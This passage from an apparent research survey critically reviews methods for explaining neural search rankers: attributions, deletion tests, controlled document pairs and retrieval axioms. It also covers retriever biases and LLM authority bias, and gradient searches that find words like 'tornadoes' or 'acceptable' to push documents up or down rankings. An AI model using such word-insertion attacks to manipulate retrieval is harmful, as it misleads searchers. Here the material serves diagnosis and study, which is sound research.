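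Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because each reference gives a different comparison. Almost any topical word can receive credit when the reference is a string of common words, while against another document about cults, the word "cult" may receive less credit and the university setting more. But an explanation against one random document also depends on which document happens to be chosen, and averaging over many such documents would make it more stable.

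The comparison with LIME is more lenient than it looks. If an article has 200 different words, a random list of 50 would contain, on average, a quarter of LIME's ten words. Fernando and colleagues also ignored the direction of the effects, so a word counted as a match even if it raised the score according to one method and lowered it according to the other. For PACRR-DRMM, extending DeepSHAP's list from 50 to 100 words added no more of LIME's words, which suggests that DeepSHAP assigned credit to fewer than 50 words.

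### Grad-CAM and the words a ranker filters out

Choi, Choi and Rhee (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Ranking Models using Grad-CAM*, applied another method from image recognition to MatchPyramid. The network scans the table of word similarities for patterns and records where it finds each one in a grid, called a feature map. Grad-CAM gives feature map Aᵏ a weight equal to the average gradient of the score over its Z cells, then adds up the weighted maps:

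$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S(Q,D)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Enlarging L to the size of the similarity table gives the contribution of each pair of query word and document word. Summing a column gives the contribution of that column's document word.

Choi and colleagues trained MatchPyramid on 350,000 queries from the 2019 Deep Learning Track and looked for effective terms, which contribute strongly to the score, and filtered terms, which are similar to the query words but contribute little.

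| Query | Effective terms | Filtered terms |
|---|---|---|
| blood diseases that are sexually transmitted | infection, borne, contact | prevention, health |
| what kind of oil is good for dry hair | sandalwood, helps, recommend, scalp | fragrance, aromatherapy |
| can hives be a sign of pregnancy | itching, hormones, change | insect |

Filtered terms are useful because they separate what the ranker could match from what it rewards. Choi and colleagues take "prevention" as a sign that the ranker captured the searcher's interest in infection. But the maximum in the formula replaces every negative contribution with zero, so we can't tell whether the ranker ignored "prevention" or counted it against the document. Enlarging the map also spreads credit over neighbouring words. Deleting "prevention" and rescoring the document would help with both problems.

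### Dense retrievers and language models

More recently, *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* (Yüksel, 2025) applied integrated gradients to dense retrievers. Its baseline was made of padding tokens, which normally fill unused space after a text. It compared a retriever before and after adaptation to financial questions and to Covid research. To explain a whole ranking, it added up each word's attributions over the top 25 documents. For one Covid query, "corona" and "disease" had high totals although the query contained neither word. A word can have a high total because it has a strong effect or because it occurs often.

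The total attribution to the titles of Covid papers was negative for the original retriever and positive for the adapted one. Each document in the adaptation data began with its title, so the retriever may have learned to give weight either to titles or to whatever words come first. Moving the title to the end would distinguish these two explanations. Yüksel acknowledges that most of the analysis uses a small sample of queries.

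Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* that two newer retrievers, DRAGON and Arctic Embed 2, still rely strongly on keyword overlap. Nouns and names made up more than 70% of the most important words for Arctic and around 50% for DRAGON. On questions about Wikipedia entities, 99% of the query words were among the more important half of the document's tokens for DRAGON, but only 30% for Arctic.

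The evidence is much better for DRAGON than for Arctic. A random half of a document's tokens would contain about half of the query words in the document, so 30% isn't evidence of keyword matching unless many query words were missing from the documents. The share of nouns also needs to be compared with their share in the passages, which is probably high in encyclopedia articles.

The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes integrated Jacobians, which extend integrated gradients to pairs of one query word and one document word in models that encode queries and documents separately. In the exact version, the pairs' contributions add up to the similarity score, but this version requires training the model further, so it explains a modified retriever. An approximate version works on existing models.

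*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces Grad-ELLM, which explains a large language model's score for its next output token by combining gradients with weights from the attention layers. That token could be "Yes" for a pointwise LLM reranker. For a listwise reranker, it would be the identifier of one document, and the attributions would cover the words of every candidate in the prompt.

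### Testing attributions by deleting words

Anand and colleagues advise caution about any conclusion from attributions unless the method has passed a rigorous evaluation.

The most common test deletes words in the order of their attributions. Suppose a document has ten words, including "carpet" and "rug", and the scorer gives it 1 if either word is present and 0 otherwise. Integrated gradients give these two words 0.5 each and the rest 0. Deleting the most important words first brings the score to 0 after two deletions. Deleting the least important first keeps the score at 1 until the last word is deleted. If the score is plotted against the number of deletions, the wide gap between the two curves indicates that the attributions put the words in a good order. The plain gradient is 0 for all ten words, so its order is no better than random.

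Randl and colleagues measured the area between the two curves for 200 MS MARCO queries with five passages each. Random attributions score 0, and higher scores are better.

| Attribution method | DRAGON | Arctic Embed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.21 | −0.18 |
| Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.48 | 0.69 |
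| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The plain gradient did so badly on Arctic that the words it ranked lowest mattered more than those it ranked highest. Integrated gradients scored best overall, but their lead over LIME is less certain. Their best scores came from one of four baselines, which replaced each word with the unknown-word token. With padding tokens, as in Yüksel's study, integrated gradients scored only 0.41 and 0.67, below LIME on both retrievers. LIME and KernelSHAP were also at a disadvantage because they had to treat neighbouring tokens as one unit in passages of more than 63 tokens.

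A check that takes less computation is whether the attributions add up to the difference in score between the document and the baseline. For Arctic's documents, the total was 77% of that difference with ten steps along the path and 98% with a hundred. This verifies the arithmetic, but the attributions can add up exactly even if the baseline is badly chosen.

The deletion test inherits the problem of damaged texts, and it favours methods that themselves work by deletion.

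The reverse test keeps only the important words and checks whether the model still behaves as before. Garouani and Mothe (2026) in effect ran this test on queries in *Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting*. For "What is actually in chicken nuggets?", integrated gradients gave attributions of 0.648 to "nuggets", 0.217 to "chicken" and less than 0.02 to each of the other words. Keeping only the words with above-average attributions shortened the query to "chicken nuggets".

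Search results got much worse with these shortened queries. On a collection of scientific claims, NDCG@10 fell from 0.68 to 0.31 for SPLADE, a retriever that weights individual words, and from 0.58 to 0.07 for the dense retriever TCT-ColBERT. On the other two collections, it fell by 28% to 46%. Words with small attributions can evidently matter a lot together. The test doesn't prove the attributions wrong, though, because a cut at the average discards most of a long query even if the attributions are accurate.

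### Agreement and known answers

Researchers also compare attribution methods with one another, as Fernando and colleagues did with LIME. Heuss and colleagues point out that much of the literature doesn't clearly define "important", which makes such tests ambiguous. In the carpet example, each word has a deletion score of 0 and an integrated gradient of 0.5, and both values are correct for what they measure. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are correct either, because LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on the ranker's output for damaged texts and can share the resulting errors.

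A firmer test uses a ranker whose workings are known. BM25 rewards only query words, so a method that credits "household" with a large part of a BM25 score for the carpet query has failed. This test doesn't work for gradients with respect to embeddings, because BM25 has no embeddings. One alternative is to give a neural ranker a useful extra input, which should then receive a high attribution. *Injecting the BM25 Score as Text Improves BERT-Based Re-rankers* (2023) added the BM25 score to a cross-encoder's input text, which improved its rankings. Integrated gradients over 100 queries with 1,000 passages each gave the score a high attribution. A stricter check would replace the score with a false one and measure the effect on the ranking.

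### Are better rankers harder to explain?

Pandian, Ganguly and MacAvaney (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Neural Rankers*, turned the question around. They fixed one attribution method and compared how well it worked on different rankers. For each of the top k documents, the method hides parts of the text, measures how much the score changes, and selects the most important extracts. The ranker then scores the documents again from these extracts alone. Mean Rank Correlation (MRC) is the average agreement between the original order M_k and the new order M̂_k over a set of queries 𝒬:

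$$\mathrm{MRC} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} \tau\big(M_k(Q), \hat{M}_k(Q)\big)$$

The table shows results for the top ten passages for each of the 54 queries in the 2020 Deep Learning Track. MonoElectra is a cross-encoder, and TCT-ColBERT was trained to imitate ColBERT.

| Ranker | NDCG@10 | MRC, one sentence | MRC, six five-word extracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
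| ColBERT | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| TCT-ColBERT | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| MonoT5 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| MonoElectra | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

Pandian and colleagues conclude that the most effective ranker isn't necessarily the most explainable, since MonoElectra had the best NDCG and ColBERT the best MRC among the neural rankers. The gap in MRC between those two is small, given that only 54 queries were tested. ColBERT and TCT-ColBERT are stronger evidence, because they had equal NDCG but very different MRC. NDCG and MRC were also only weakly correlated across individual queries, and for MonoT5 the correlation was negative.

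But MRC probably doesn't measure explainability. BM25 is the one ranker here that anyone can explain completely, yet it scores only 0.40 with sentences, below two of the neural rankers. BM25 adds up matches from the whole passage, so a single sentence can't reproduce its score. A high MRC means that a short extract carries most of the information behind the order. A low MRC may mean that the ranker uses the whole text, the method picked the wrong extract, or the top ten scores were so close that any edit would reshuffle them. For passages, the method also ignores whether hiding an extract raised or lowered the score, so it can select a sentence that lowered the passage's score.

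### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it is true of the model, and plausible if it makes sense to a reader. Deletion tests and tests on known rankers assess faithfulness, while human judgement mostly assesses plausibility.

Choi and colleagues used Grad-CAM to choose a 20-word snippet from each document and compared it with the snippet containing the most query words. The two were identical for 83% of 5,000 documents. From the rest, they picked ten pairs with clear differences and asked 87 people which snippet was more relevant. People chose the Grad-CAM snippet 78% of the time. This is good evidence that the snippets are useful, at least in those ten cases, but the judges could not know which words had affected MatchPyramid's score.

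Pandian and colleagues measure agreement with people separately, using Mean Explanation Relevance (MER), the similarity between the selected extracts and the passages that assessors marked as relevant. On full documents, MonoElectra had the highest MRC for the top ten (0.25), while TCT-ColBERT had the highest MER (0.21, against 0.18 to 0.20 for the other neural rankers). A low MER is hard to interpret because the attribution method may have missed the text the ranker used, or it may have correctly found that the ranker used irrelevant text.

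This ambiguity matters for research on content preferences because a faithful explanation of a spurious preference looks wrong. Suppose a ranker scores a page on wine stains highly because it contains the word "Wikipedia". A faithful explanation would highlight "Wikipedia", but human judges would probably prefer one that highlighted plausible words such as "vinegar" and "dab". Choosing attribution methods by human approval would therefore favour those that hide such preferences. Saha and colleagues report that participants at a 2025 workshop on explainable search generally acknowledged that there is no definitive way to evaluate explanations. Until there is one, a strange word with a high attribution is best treated as a hypothesis to test by editing documents.

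## Controlled pairs of documents that differ in one property

Editing one document tests a hypothesis about one text. To learn whether a ranker favours a property more generally, researchers build hundreds or thousands of document pairs. The two documents in a pair are alike except for one named property, such as length or word order. The ranker scores both for the same query, and the researchers report how often and by how much it favours the document with the property. For pair i, the difference is

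$$\Delta_i = f(q_i, d_i^{+}) - f(q_i, d_i^{-})$$

where d⁺ has the property and d⁻ lacks it.

Controlled pairs support a causal claim because a ranker that scores documents one at a time always gives the same text the same score. The score difference Δᵢ is therefore the exact effect of replacing one text with the other. The experimenter has held the rest of the text fixed, which nobody can do when reading ranked lists. Statistics are needed only to generalize from the tested pairs to others like them.

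The edit that creates a controlled pair may change more than the intended property. Adding a query word to the end of a passage raises the word's count, but it also makes the passage longer and less grammatical, and Δᵢ measures the combined effect of these changes. Even a reliable effect may matter little in practice, because it is too small to change a rank or because the documents that compete for real queries rarely differ in that way.

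Researchers have used controlled pairs to study many properties, including car brands (covered in the next section) and whether a human or a machine wrote the document (covered in a later section).

### Retrieval axioms

The first properties that researchers tested came from theory. Fang, Tao and Zhai (2004), in *A Formal Study of Information Retrieval Heuristics*, defined constraints that any reasonable ranking formula should satisfy, which later work calls retrieval axioms. Two of them concern a query with a single word and documents of equal length:

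- TFC1: a document that contains the query word more often should score higher.
- TFC2: each further occurrence should add less than the one before. If three documents contain the word once, twice and three times, the gap between the first two scores should be larger than the gap between the last two.

BM25 satisfies both. But axioms describe how a formula should behave, and real formulas often don't fully satisfy them. *A Formal Study of Information Retrieval Heuristics* found that none of the formulas it examined satisfied every axiom unconditionally.

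*Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics* (2022) turned nine axioms into tests for a BERT ranker. For each axiom, it assembled documents that met the axiom's conditions and checked whether BERT scored them in the order the axiom prescribes.

Real documents of exactly equal length are scarce, so some researchers make their own pairs. *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025) describes two edits for the TFC1 axiom, which requires documents of equal length. One adds a query word to the start or end of a document. The other replaces every occurrence of a query word with a filler token, which keeps the length the same.

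*Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (2024) used controlled document pairs to find where a network computes term frequency. It warns that the position of the added word can change the score, more for some queries than for others. It also advises caution about inserting words at random positions, because a word that lands in the middle of a phrase may break it up, and the score then reflects both the benefit of the extra word and the damage to the phrase.

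Völske, Bondarenko and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, tested how well 20 axioms together explain a ranker's ordering of documents. They used real documents and relaxed the axioms' conditions. Their version of TFC1 applies when two documents differ by at most 10% in length and at least 10% in their count of query words. For each preference pair, each axiom favors one document, the other or neither. They trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict the ranker's choice from these results. The table shows the share of held-out pairs predicted correctly when each query had its own forest. Guessing would give 0.5.

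| Collection | Ranker | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Robust04 | BM25 | 0.75 |
| Robust04 | MatchPyramid | 0.67 |
| Robust04 | DRMM | 0.68 |
| Robust04 | PACRR-DRMM | 0.72 |
| MS MARCO documents | BM25 | 0.64 |
| MS MARCO documents | BERT, scored by best passage | 0.59 |
| MS MARCO documents | BERT, scored by best sentences | 0.61 |

When one forest had to cover all the queries, the result for the passage-based BERT ranker fell to between 0.54 and 0.55.

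The forest predicted only 64% of BM25's MS MARCO pairs, even though the axioms cover everything that BM25 uses. An axiom's vote records which document has more of something but not how much more, so it loses a great deal of information. The BERT rankers were only three to five points harder to predict than BM25, which is evidence against the idea that BERT mostly uses content that the axioms ignore.

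The axioms that the forest relied on can also be misleading. One of the three most important for BM25 on Robust04 favors documents whose query words are close together, although BM25 ignores word positions. The axiom is probably useful because documents with closely grouped query words also contain all of the query words. Völske and colleagues acknowledge that an axiom can work for reasons incidental to the ranker's own criteria. They also found that the axioms predicted pairs with large score gaps much better than pairs with small ones. Because their pairs were real documents that differed in many ways, these results are associations.

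### Matched, edited and borrowed pairs

Axioms mostly concern query words and document length, so they can't show whether a ranker cares about grammar or truth. MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2022), in *ABNIRML*, therefore built a wider set of tests. They obtained document pairs in three ways:

- Measure and match: find real documents that agree on one measurement and differ on another, such as two passages with the same counts of query words but different relevance grades.
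- Textual manipulation: edit real documents, for example by shuffling the words in each sentence.
- Dataset transfer: borrow pairs that people wrote for another purpose, such as sentences before and after a correction for fluency.

The scoring rule ignores small differences. A pair counts as +1 if the score difference Δᵢ is above a threshold δ, −1 if it is below −δ, and 0 otherwise. The ranker's test score is the average over all pairs, from −1 to 1. Each ranker has its own δ, the median gap between neighbouring documents in its top ten for the 2019 Deep Learning queries. In the earlier yoga list, the gaps between the top five scores were 0.03, 0.03, 0 and 0.02, with a median of 0.025. With that median as δ, an edit that raised a score by 0.01 would count as neutral.

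An average of +0.3 can mean that the ranker favoured the property in 30% of pairs and was neutral in the rest, or that it favoured it in 65% and disfavoured it in 35%. Telling these apart requires the individual results.

The table shows some of the results. A positive number means the ranker favoured the document described in the row. BERT and T5 are cross-encoders, and ANCE is a dense retriever.

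| Favoured document, if positive | BM25 | BERT | T5 (large) | ColBERT | ANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More relevant, same counts of query words | −0.03 | +0.34 | +0.53 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 0.00 | −0.38 | −0.76 | −0.76 | −0.40 |
| Sentences shuffled | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| Irrelevant sentence added at the end | −0.03 | +0.26 | +0.27 | +0.33 | +0.39 |
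| True answer rather than false, people | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.14 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| True answer rather than false, organisations | +0.01 | +0.07 | +0.38 | +0.19 | +0.13 |

The first row shows that the neural rankers recognize relevance beyond the number of query words. But among passages with the same relevance grade, the four neural rankers in the table still favoured those with more query words, with scores of +0.35 to +0.42.

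Shuffling words greatly lowered the neural rankers' scores, as expected if they use grammar and phrases. SBERT, a dense retriever not trained on search relevance, scored only −0.06 on the same test, so MacAvaney and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to relevance training rather than to the underlying language model. As with deleted words, part of the drop may also occur because the text is unusual. In a milder test that shuffled only the prepositions, T5 still scored −0.31, but BERT scored −0.01.

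Shuffling sentences, which keeps each sentence intact, had a much smaller effect. MacAvaney and colleagues suggest that the rankers may use the order of topics in a passage, or may prefer passages with the answer near the start. Moving only the sentence with the answer would help distinguish between these explanations.

To test whether rankers prefer factually correct text, MacAvaney and colleagues took questions and passages from Natural Questions and replaced the answer with another of the same type and length. T5 favoured the true version for every type of answer, while BERT was close to neutral. The researchers conclude that T5 and ColBERT use real-world knowledge as a ranking signal.

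These results may reflect word association rather than factual knowledge. In the same study, word mover's distance, which only compares fixed word vectors, scored +0.16 to +0.34 on these tests, close to T5's +0.14 to +0.38. Fixed word vectors reflect which words occur in similar contexts. A ranker could therefore favour "Paris" in a passage about the capital of France because "Paris" and "France" are associated, even if it has no information about which city is the capital. A harder test would use false answers that are as closely associated with the question as the true one.

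MacAvaney and colleagues compared pairs of paraphrased sentences and found that the two scores differed by more than the threshold δ in 82% of pairs for BERT and 88% for T5. Because most paraphrases change the score this much, a change in score after an edit is unremarkable unless the changes tend to go in one direction across pairs.

They also trained the BERT ranker five times with different random seeds. On the test that removes stopwords and punctuation, the five copies scored anywhere from −0.33 to +0.31. One copy clearly preferred the stripped text and another clearly preferred the original, although the architecture and training data were the same. Scores varied less between copies on tests that used matched real documents (average standard deviation 0.035) than on tests that used edited documents (0.112). A preference found in one trained ranker may therefore not hold for others of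 the same type.

### Short, early, literal and repetitive documents

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used Re-DocRED to control where a document states a fact. Re-DocRED is a collection of Wikipedia texts in which annotators marked relations between a subject and another entity, along with the sentences that express them. A template turns each relation into a question. For example, the relation between the game "Assassin's Creed Unity" and Ubisoft becomes "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", with Ubisoft as the answer. Fayyaz and colleagues kept only cases where a single sentence, the evidence sentence, contains both the subject and the answer. They then built 250 pairs for each property.

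| Property | Document with the property | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Evidence sentence alone | Evidence sentence, then other sentences from the article that mention neither subject nor answer |
| Position | Evidence sentence first | Same sentences, with the evidence sentence last |
| Literal match | Subject's shortest name, as in the query | Subject's longest name |
| Repetition | Evidence sentence and two others that name the subject | Evidence sentence and two others that don't |

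Both documents in each of these pairs contain the answer. In a fifth test, one document opens with the evidence sentence, and the other opens with a sentence that is about the subject but lacks the answer.

For each test and each of six dense retrievers, the paper reports a paired t-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here, Δ̄ is the average difference in score, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and n is the number of pairs. With 250 pairs, values beyond ±1.97 are statistically significant at the 5% level.

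The retrievers favoured documents that were short, had the relevant text early, matched the query's wording or repeated themselves. They usually favoured documents with the answer too, but often less strongly. Contriever, which learned from unlabelled text, scored documents without the answer higher on average. A version trained on MS MARCO did better.

For literal matching, t ranged from 13.3 to 17.2. These values are large partly because t grows with the number of pairs. Dividing t by √250 gives an average difference of 0.84 to 1.09 standard deviations. If the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, the retrievers favoured the exact name in about 80% to 86% of pairs. This is a strong tendency, but t doesn't measure how many ranks the document would gain in a real search.

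The position test has the cleanest pairs because both documents contain the same sentences. The brevity pairs are harder to interpret because the extra sentences in the longer document never mention the subject, making the document less focused as well as longer. Fayyaz and colleagues propose that unrelated content dilutes the evidence when a retriever compresses a document into one vector. In the ABNIRML tests, however, adding a single irrelevant sentence raised the scores of ANCE, another dense retriever. Adding sentences about the subject would show whether length matters by itself.

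The repetition pairs have a similar problem, since two sentences that name the subject also differ in content from two that don't. The literal pairs can also change more than the match with the query. In one example, the name changes from "Seyhun" to "Houshang Seyhoun", which adds a first name as well as changing the spelling.

Fayyaz and colleagues then paired a document that combines several properties but lacks the answer with one that contains the answer. The first document, the foil, repeats the subject's name twice and then adds a sentence that mentions the subject. For the question about the publisher, the foil repeats the game's title and adds that the game received mixed reviews. The other document contains the evidence sentence, with the same four sentences about a town in Nigeria before and after it.

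The six retrievers ranked the foil above the document with the answer in 97.6% to 99.6% of pairs. ColBERT did so in 92.4% of pairs, and ReasonIR-8B, a much larger retriever, in 92.0%. When the foil also contained a false answer, the six retrievers ranked it higher in 98.8% to 100% of pairs. GPT-4o models did worse when answering from this false document than with no document.

These results show that a document containing the answer can still lose to a useless one, which is important for anyone worried about manipulation. They can't show which property caused the loss, because the two documents differ in length, topic, position and repetition all at once. The losing document is also very artificial. Eight of its nine sentences are about a Nigerian town, so a vector that summarizes the whole text arguably should be far from a question about a video game.

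Performance on ordinary documents was much better. In a search over 105,925 documents from the same source, the six retrievers placed the right one in the top ten for 53% to 63% of 7,170 queries. Before designing the tests, Fayyaz and colleagues had annotated 60 retrieval errors. They noted a long document in 33, a failure to match different forms of a name in 11, and the position of the evidence in only 2. So position clearly affects scores in controlled pairs but seems to have caused few of these errors. The count for long documents is hard to interpret without knowing how often they also appear in successful searches.

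### Does rewriting the query remove these biases?

Systems that retrieve text for a chatbot often rewrite the user's query first. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating*, tested whether this reduces the four biases, using 200 of the document pairs for each one. Their six retrievers included ColBERT and five of the dense retrievers above. They compared the original query with five alternatives:

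- Plain rewriting: a language model rephrases the query, for example from "Where was Cesare Mori born?" to "What is the birthplace of Cesare Mori?"
- HyDE: the model writes an imaginary passage that answers the query, and the passage replaces the query.
- Query2Doc: the model writes such a passage and adds it to the query.
- HyDE-CPT and Query2Doc-CPT: the same two methods after further training of the language model on the article behind the document pair.

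With the original queries, the average size of t was 8.72, and it was highest for brevity (15.57). Plain rewriting lowered the overall average to 4.02, more than any other method. But t can fall without any reduction in the average preference. For example, if 200 pairs have an average difference of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, t is 7.1. If rewriting the queries doubles the standard deviation, t falls to 3.5, even though the average difference is still 1.

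To check for this, Goyal and colleagues measured how strongly the retrievers' scores correlated with each property across the documents. A real reduction in bias should weaken the correlation. The table shows the percentage change in the correlation's size for length and position, and how often the retriever CoCoDR chose the document with the answer over the foil.

| Query | Average size of t | Correlation with length | Correlation with position | CoCoDR chose the answer |
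|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.72 | (0.36) | (0.11) | 2.0% |
| Plain rewriting | 4.02 | −10% | +373% | 3.6% |
| HyDE | 6.95 | −56% | +2% | 20.0% |
| HyDE-CPT | 6.78 | −49% | −54% | 26.0% |
| Query2Doc | 6.15 | −48% | +55% | 18.0% |
| Query2Doc-CPT | 6.07 | −53% | −23% | 19.2% |

(The figures in brackets are the original correlations.)

Goyal and colleagues conclude that plain rewriting mostly masks bias by adding noise, while methods that generate a passage can reduce the bias. The foil results fit this conclusion for CoCoDR, but the other two retrievers in that comparison, RetroMAE and Contriever, never chose the answer more than 5.2% of the time. None of the five methods weakened the correlation with repetition.

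The masking explanation is plausible, but comparing the average and standard deviation of Δᵢ before and after rewriting would test it more directly. The 373% increase starts from a very weak correlation, and if it is an average of percentage increases across retrievers, a single retriever with a correlation near zero could account for much of it.

The success of the CPT methods may not carry over to real searches. Their language model trained on the article that contains the answer, so the passage it generates may already state the answer. A search engine can't train on the article before finding it. A generated passage can also weaken a correlation if it doesn't address the query. For the question about Cesare Mori's birthplace, HyDE produced a passage about the death of Cesare Borgia.

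Rewriting the query has limited effect because it changes a dense retriever's vector for the query but not its vectors for the documents. Goyal and colleagues therefore suggest that rewriting affects literal matching, which depends on the comparison between query and document, but that correcting biases within the document vectors, particularly position bias, probably requires a different retriever.

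### The same paper with different credentials

A search result can also include facts about its source. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models by giving them a research question and ten computer science papers and asking for the paper that best addressed the question. Each paper came with its title, abstract and details of its authors, venue and citations. The experimenters kept the title and abstract fixed and varied five signals of authority: the venue's prestige, the authors' median h-index (a measure of how often others cite their work), their highest h-index, the number of citations, and the authors' institutions.

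One condition swapped these details between high-authority and low-authority papers. Another gave papers of middling authority an elite venue, elite institutions and inflated numbers. The ten papers stayed in the same order for each of the 250 questions, so position can't explain a change.

The models changed their choice in 39.2% of cases after the swap and in 21.7% after the boost. For the swap, the rate ranged from 22.4% for GPT-5.4 to 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of these changes may be random, because Jinadu and colleagues left the models at their default settings, which usually include some randomness in the choice of words. Identical content is therefore not enough to attribute every change to authority, as they do. Running the original condition twice would show how often a model's choice changes without any edit.

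The overall distribution of choices is better evidence, because randomness alone shouldn't shift it systematically. The highest-authority papers received 52.1% of the recommendations with their real details but 32.5% with swapped details, while the share of the low-authority papers rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. The models were evidently responding to the credentials as well as the abstracts. The boost had a far smaller effect, raising the share of middling papers from 20.8% to 22.8%. Many of the changes in that condition may therefore have been random, though 68.2% of them were to a paper with higher authority.

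To find out which signals matter most, the experimenters ran a pilot on three small open models, pairing one paper's content with the details of each of the ten candidates. They fitted a logistic regression to the choices and combined its coefficients with a second measure of importance. Venue prestige had a weight of 0.35, the median h-index 0.29, the highest h-index 0.19, citations 0.14 and institutions 0.03. The weights come from those three models, and the larger commercial models could rank the signals differently.

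Jinadu and colleagues call the effect a bias because the prompt asked only for the paper that best addressed the question, though a searcher may reasonably want papers from respected venues. When they told the models to ignore prestige and judge only the abstract, the share of cases in which the models changed their choice after the swap fell from 44.2% to 31.4%. The share of the models' written justifications that mentioned authority fell much further, from 31.6% to 7.6%. Anyone who relied on the justifications would have concluded that the instruction had nearly eliminated the bias.

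## Searching the whole vocabulary for favoured words

Deletion tests and attributions can only measure the effect of words that a document already contains. If adding "tornadoes" would raise the score of almost any page about carpets, neither method could reveal this on a page without the word. A controlled pair could test the word, but only once someone has thought of it. *Discovering Biases in Information Retrieval Models Using Relevance Thesaurus as Global Explanation* points out a second problem: a word's measured effect in one document may depend on the words around it, so it doesn't predict the word's effect in other documents.

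Finding preferences that nobody has guessed requires a search over the vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,500 tokens, so trying each one in one document under one query takes about 30,500 runs of the ranker. Repeating this for 200 queries takes about six million runs, which is feasible with a small ranker, but an exact search over combinations of words quickly becomes infeasible. Researchers have therefore estimated the effects from gradients, trained a second network to score pairs of words, or restricted the search to single-token texts.

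### Estimating every word's effect from one gradient

Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, set out to attack BERT cross-encoders, but their method also works as a diagnostic. Their program puts a placeholder (the mask token) into the document and computes the gradient of the score with respect to the placeholder's embedding. The estimated effect of putting word v there instead is

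$$\hat{\Delta}(v) = (e_v - e_x)\cdot \nabla_{e_x} f(q,d)$$

where e_x is the embedding of the placeholder and e_v that of the word. The gradient is the same for every candidate word, so one backward pass gives an estimate for the entire vocabulary.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, the placeholder's embedding were (0, 0), and the gradient were (0.5, −0.2). A word with the embedding (4, 1) would then have an estimated effect of 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = +1.8, and a word with the embedding (−3, 2) would have an estimated effect of −1.9. The program would try the first word to promote the document and the second to demote it.

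A gradient is accurate only for small changes, so the program repeats the search until the ranker's score stops improving. To add several words, it keeps a handful of the best combinations at each step. The set of words it finds does change the score, but the gradient may miss other words that have a strong effect.

Wang and colleagues ran the search in two versions. The per-query version chooses words separately for each query. The all-query version looks for one set of words x that gives the lowest average score over all queries and their documents (or the highest, for promotion):

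$$\arg\min_x\; \mathbb{E}_{(q,d)}\big[f(q,\, d+x)\big]$$

This comes close to testing whether some words help or hurt under every query, but an average can be low even if the words do nothing for some queries.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT once on ClueWeb09 pages and once on MS MARCO passages. From the 100 candidates for each query, they tried to demote ten documents in the top fifty and promote ten in the bottom fifty by adding words at the start. On MS MARCO, adding three words lifted passages on average from below fiftieth place into the top three, and could also send high-ranked passages to the last few places. Random words moved documents much less.

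On the longer ClueWeb09 pages, five words produced rank shifts of around 80. The figure is probably a percentage of the largest possible shift, since a document from the bottom fifty can rise by only about 75 places on average.

The jump into the top three is less alarming than it sounds because about half of the words chosen to promote passages were query words. Wang and colleagues consider this a sanity check on the search. Any reasonable ranker, including BM25, should raise a passage for "lymphoma in dogs" when "lymphoma" is added to it. Measuring the spurious part of the effect would require banning query words from the search and seeing how far the passages still rise.

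### Words that recur across queries

The all-query search has to add the same words for every query, so it can't succeed just by repeating the query. The words it found for promoting documents were "Hinduism", "earthquakes", "childbirth", "tornadoes" and "Wikipedia". The per-query searches often found similar words, with "tornadoes" and "hurricane" among the most frequent choices for many queries.

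For demotion, the recurring words included "acceptable", "competition" and "rayon". The chart of attack words in Lyu's thesis shows results from this study, and Wang and colleagues state that those words lowered documents in the ranking. "Acceptable" also recurred when the program replaced words inside the documents instead of adding words at the start, and it was one of the five words from the all-query search.

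Wang and colleagues tested how well the recurring words transfer by adding the five most frequent ones to all the top-ranked documents. The documents fell by 83 places on average, compared with 79 for the five words from the all-query search. Choosing words by frequency thus worked slightly better than the search designed to find such a set, which confirms that the search can miss effective words.

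The words were always added as a group, though, so we don't know what "tornadoes" or "acceptable" does on its own. We also can't tell from an average fall of 83 places how many queries were unaffected. A direct test would add each word alone to many documents, compare its effect with that of neutral words of the same length, and report the share of queries for which the document rose.

"Wikipedia" was also a frequent explanation term in Lyu and Anand's MULTIPLEX experiments, where it could have stood for the style of the pages. Here the program added only the word, so at least part of the preference may be for the word itself.

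### Do the topics come from BERT or from the training data?

When Wang and colleagues plotted every word that the per-query searches had chosen at least twice, the promoting words formed groups related to nature, religion, ethnicity and medicine for both datasets. Medicine was especially prominent for MS MARCO, while religion and nature were slightly more prominent for ClueWeb09. The demoting words showed no clear topics.

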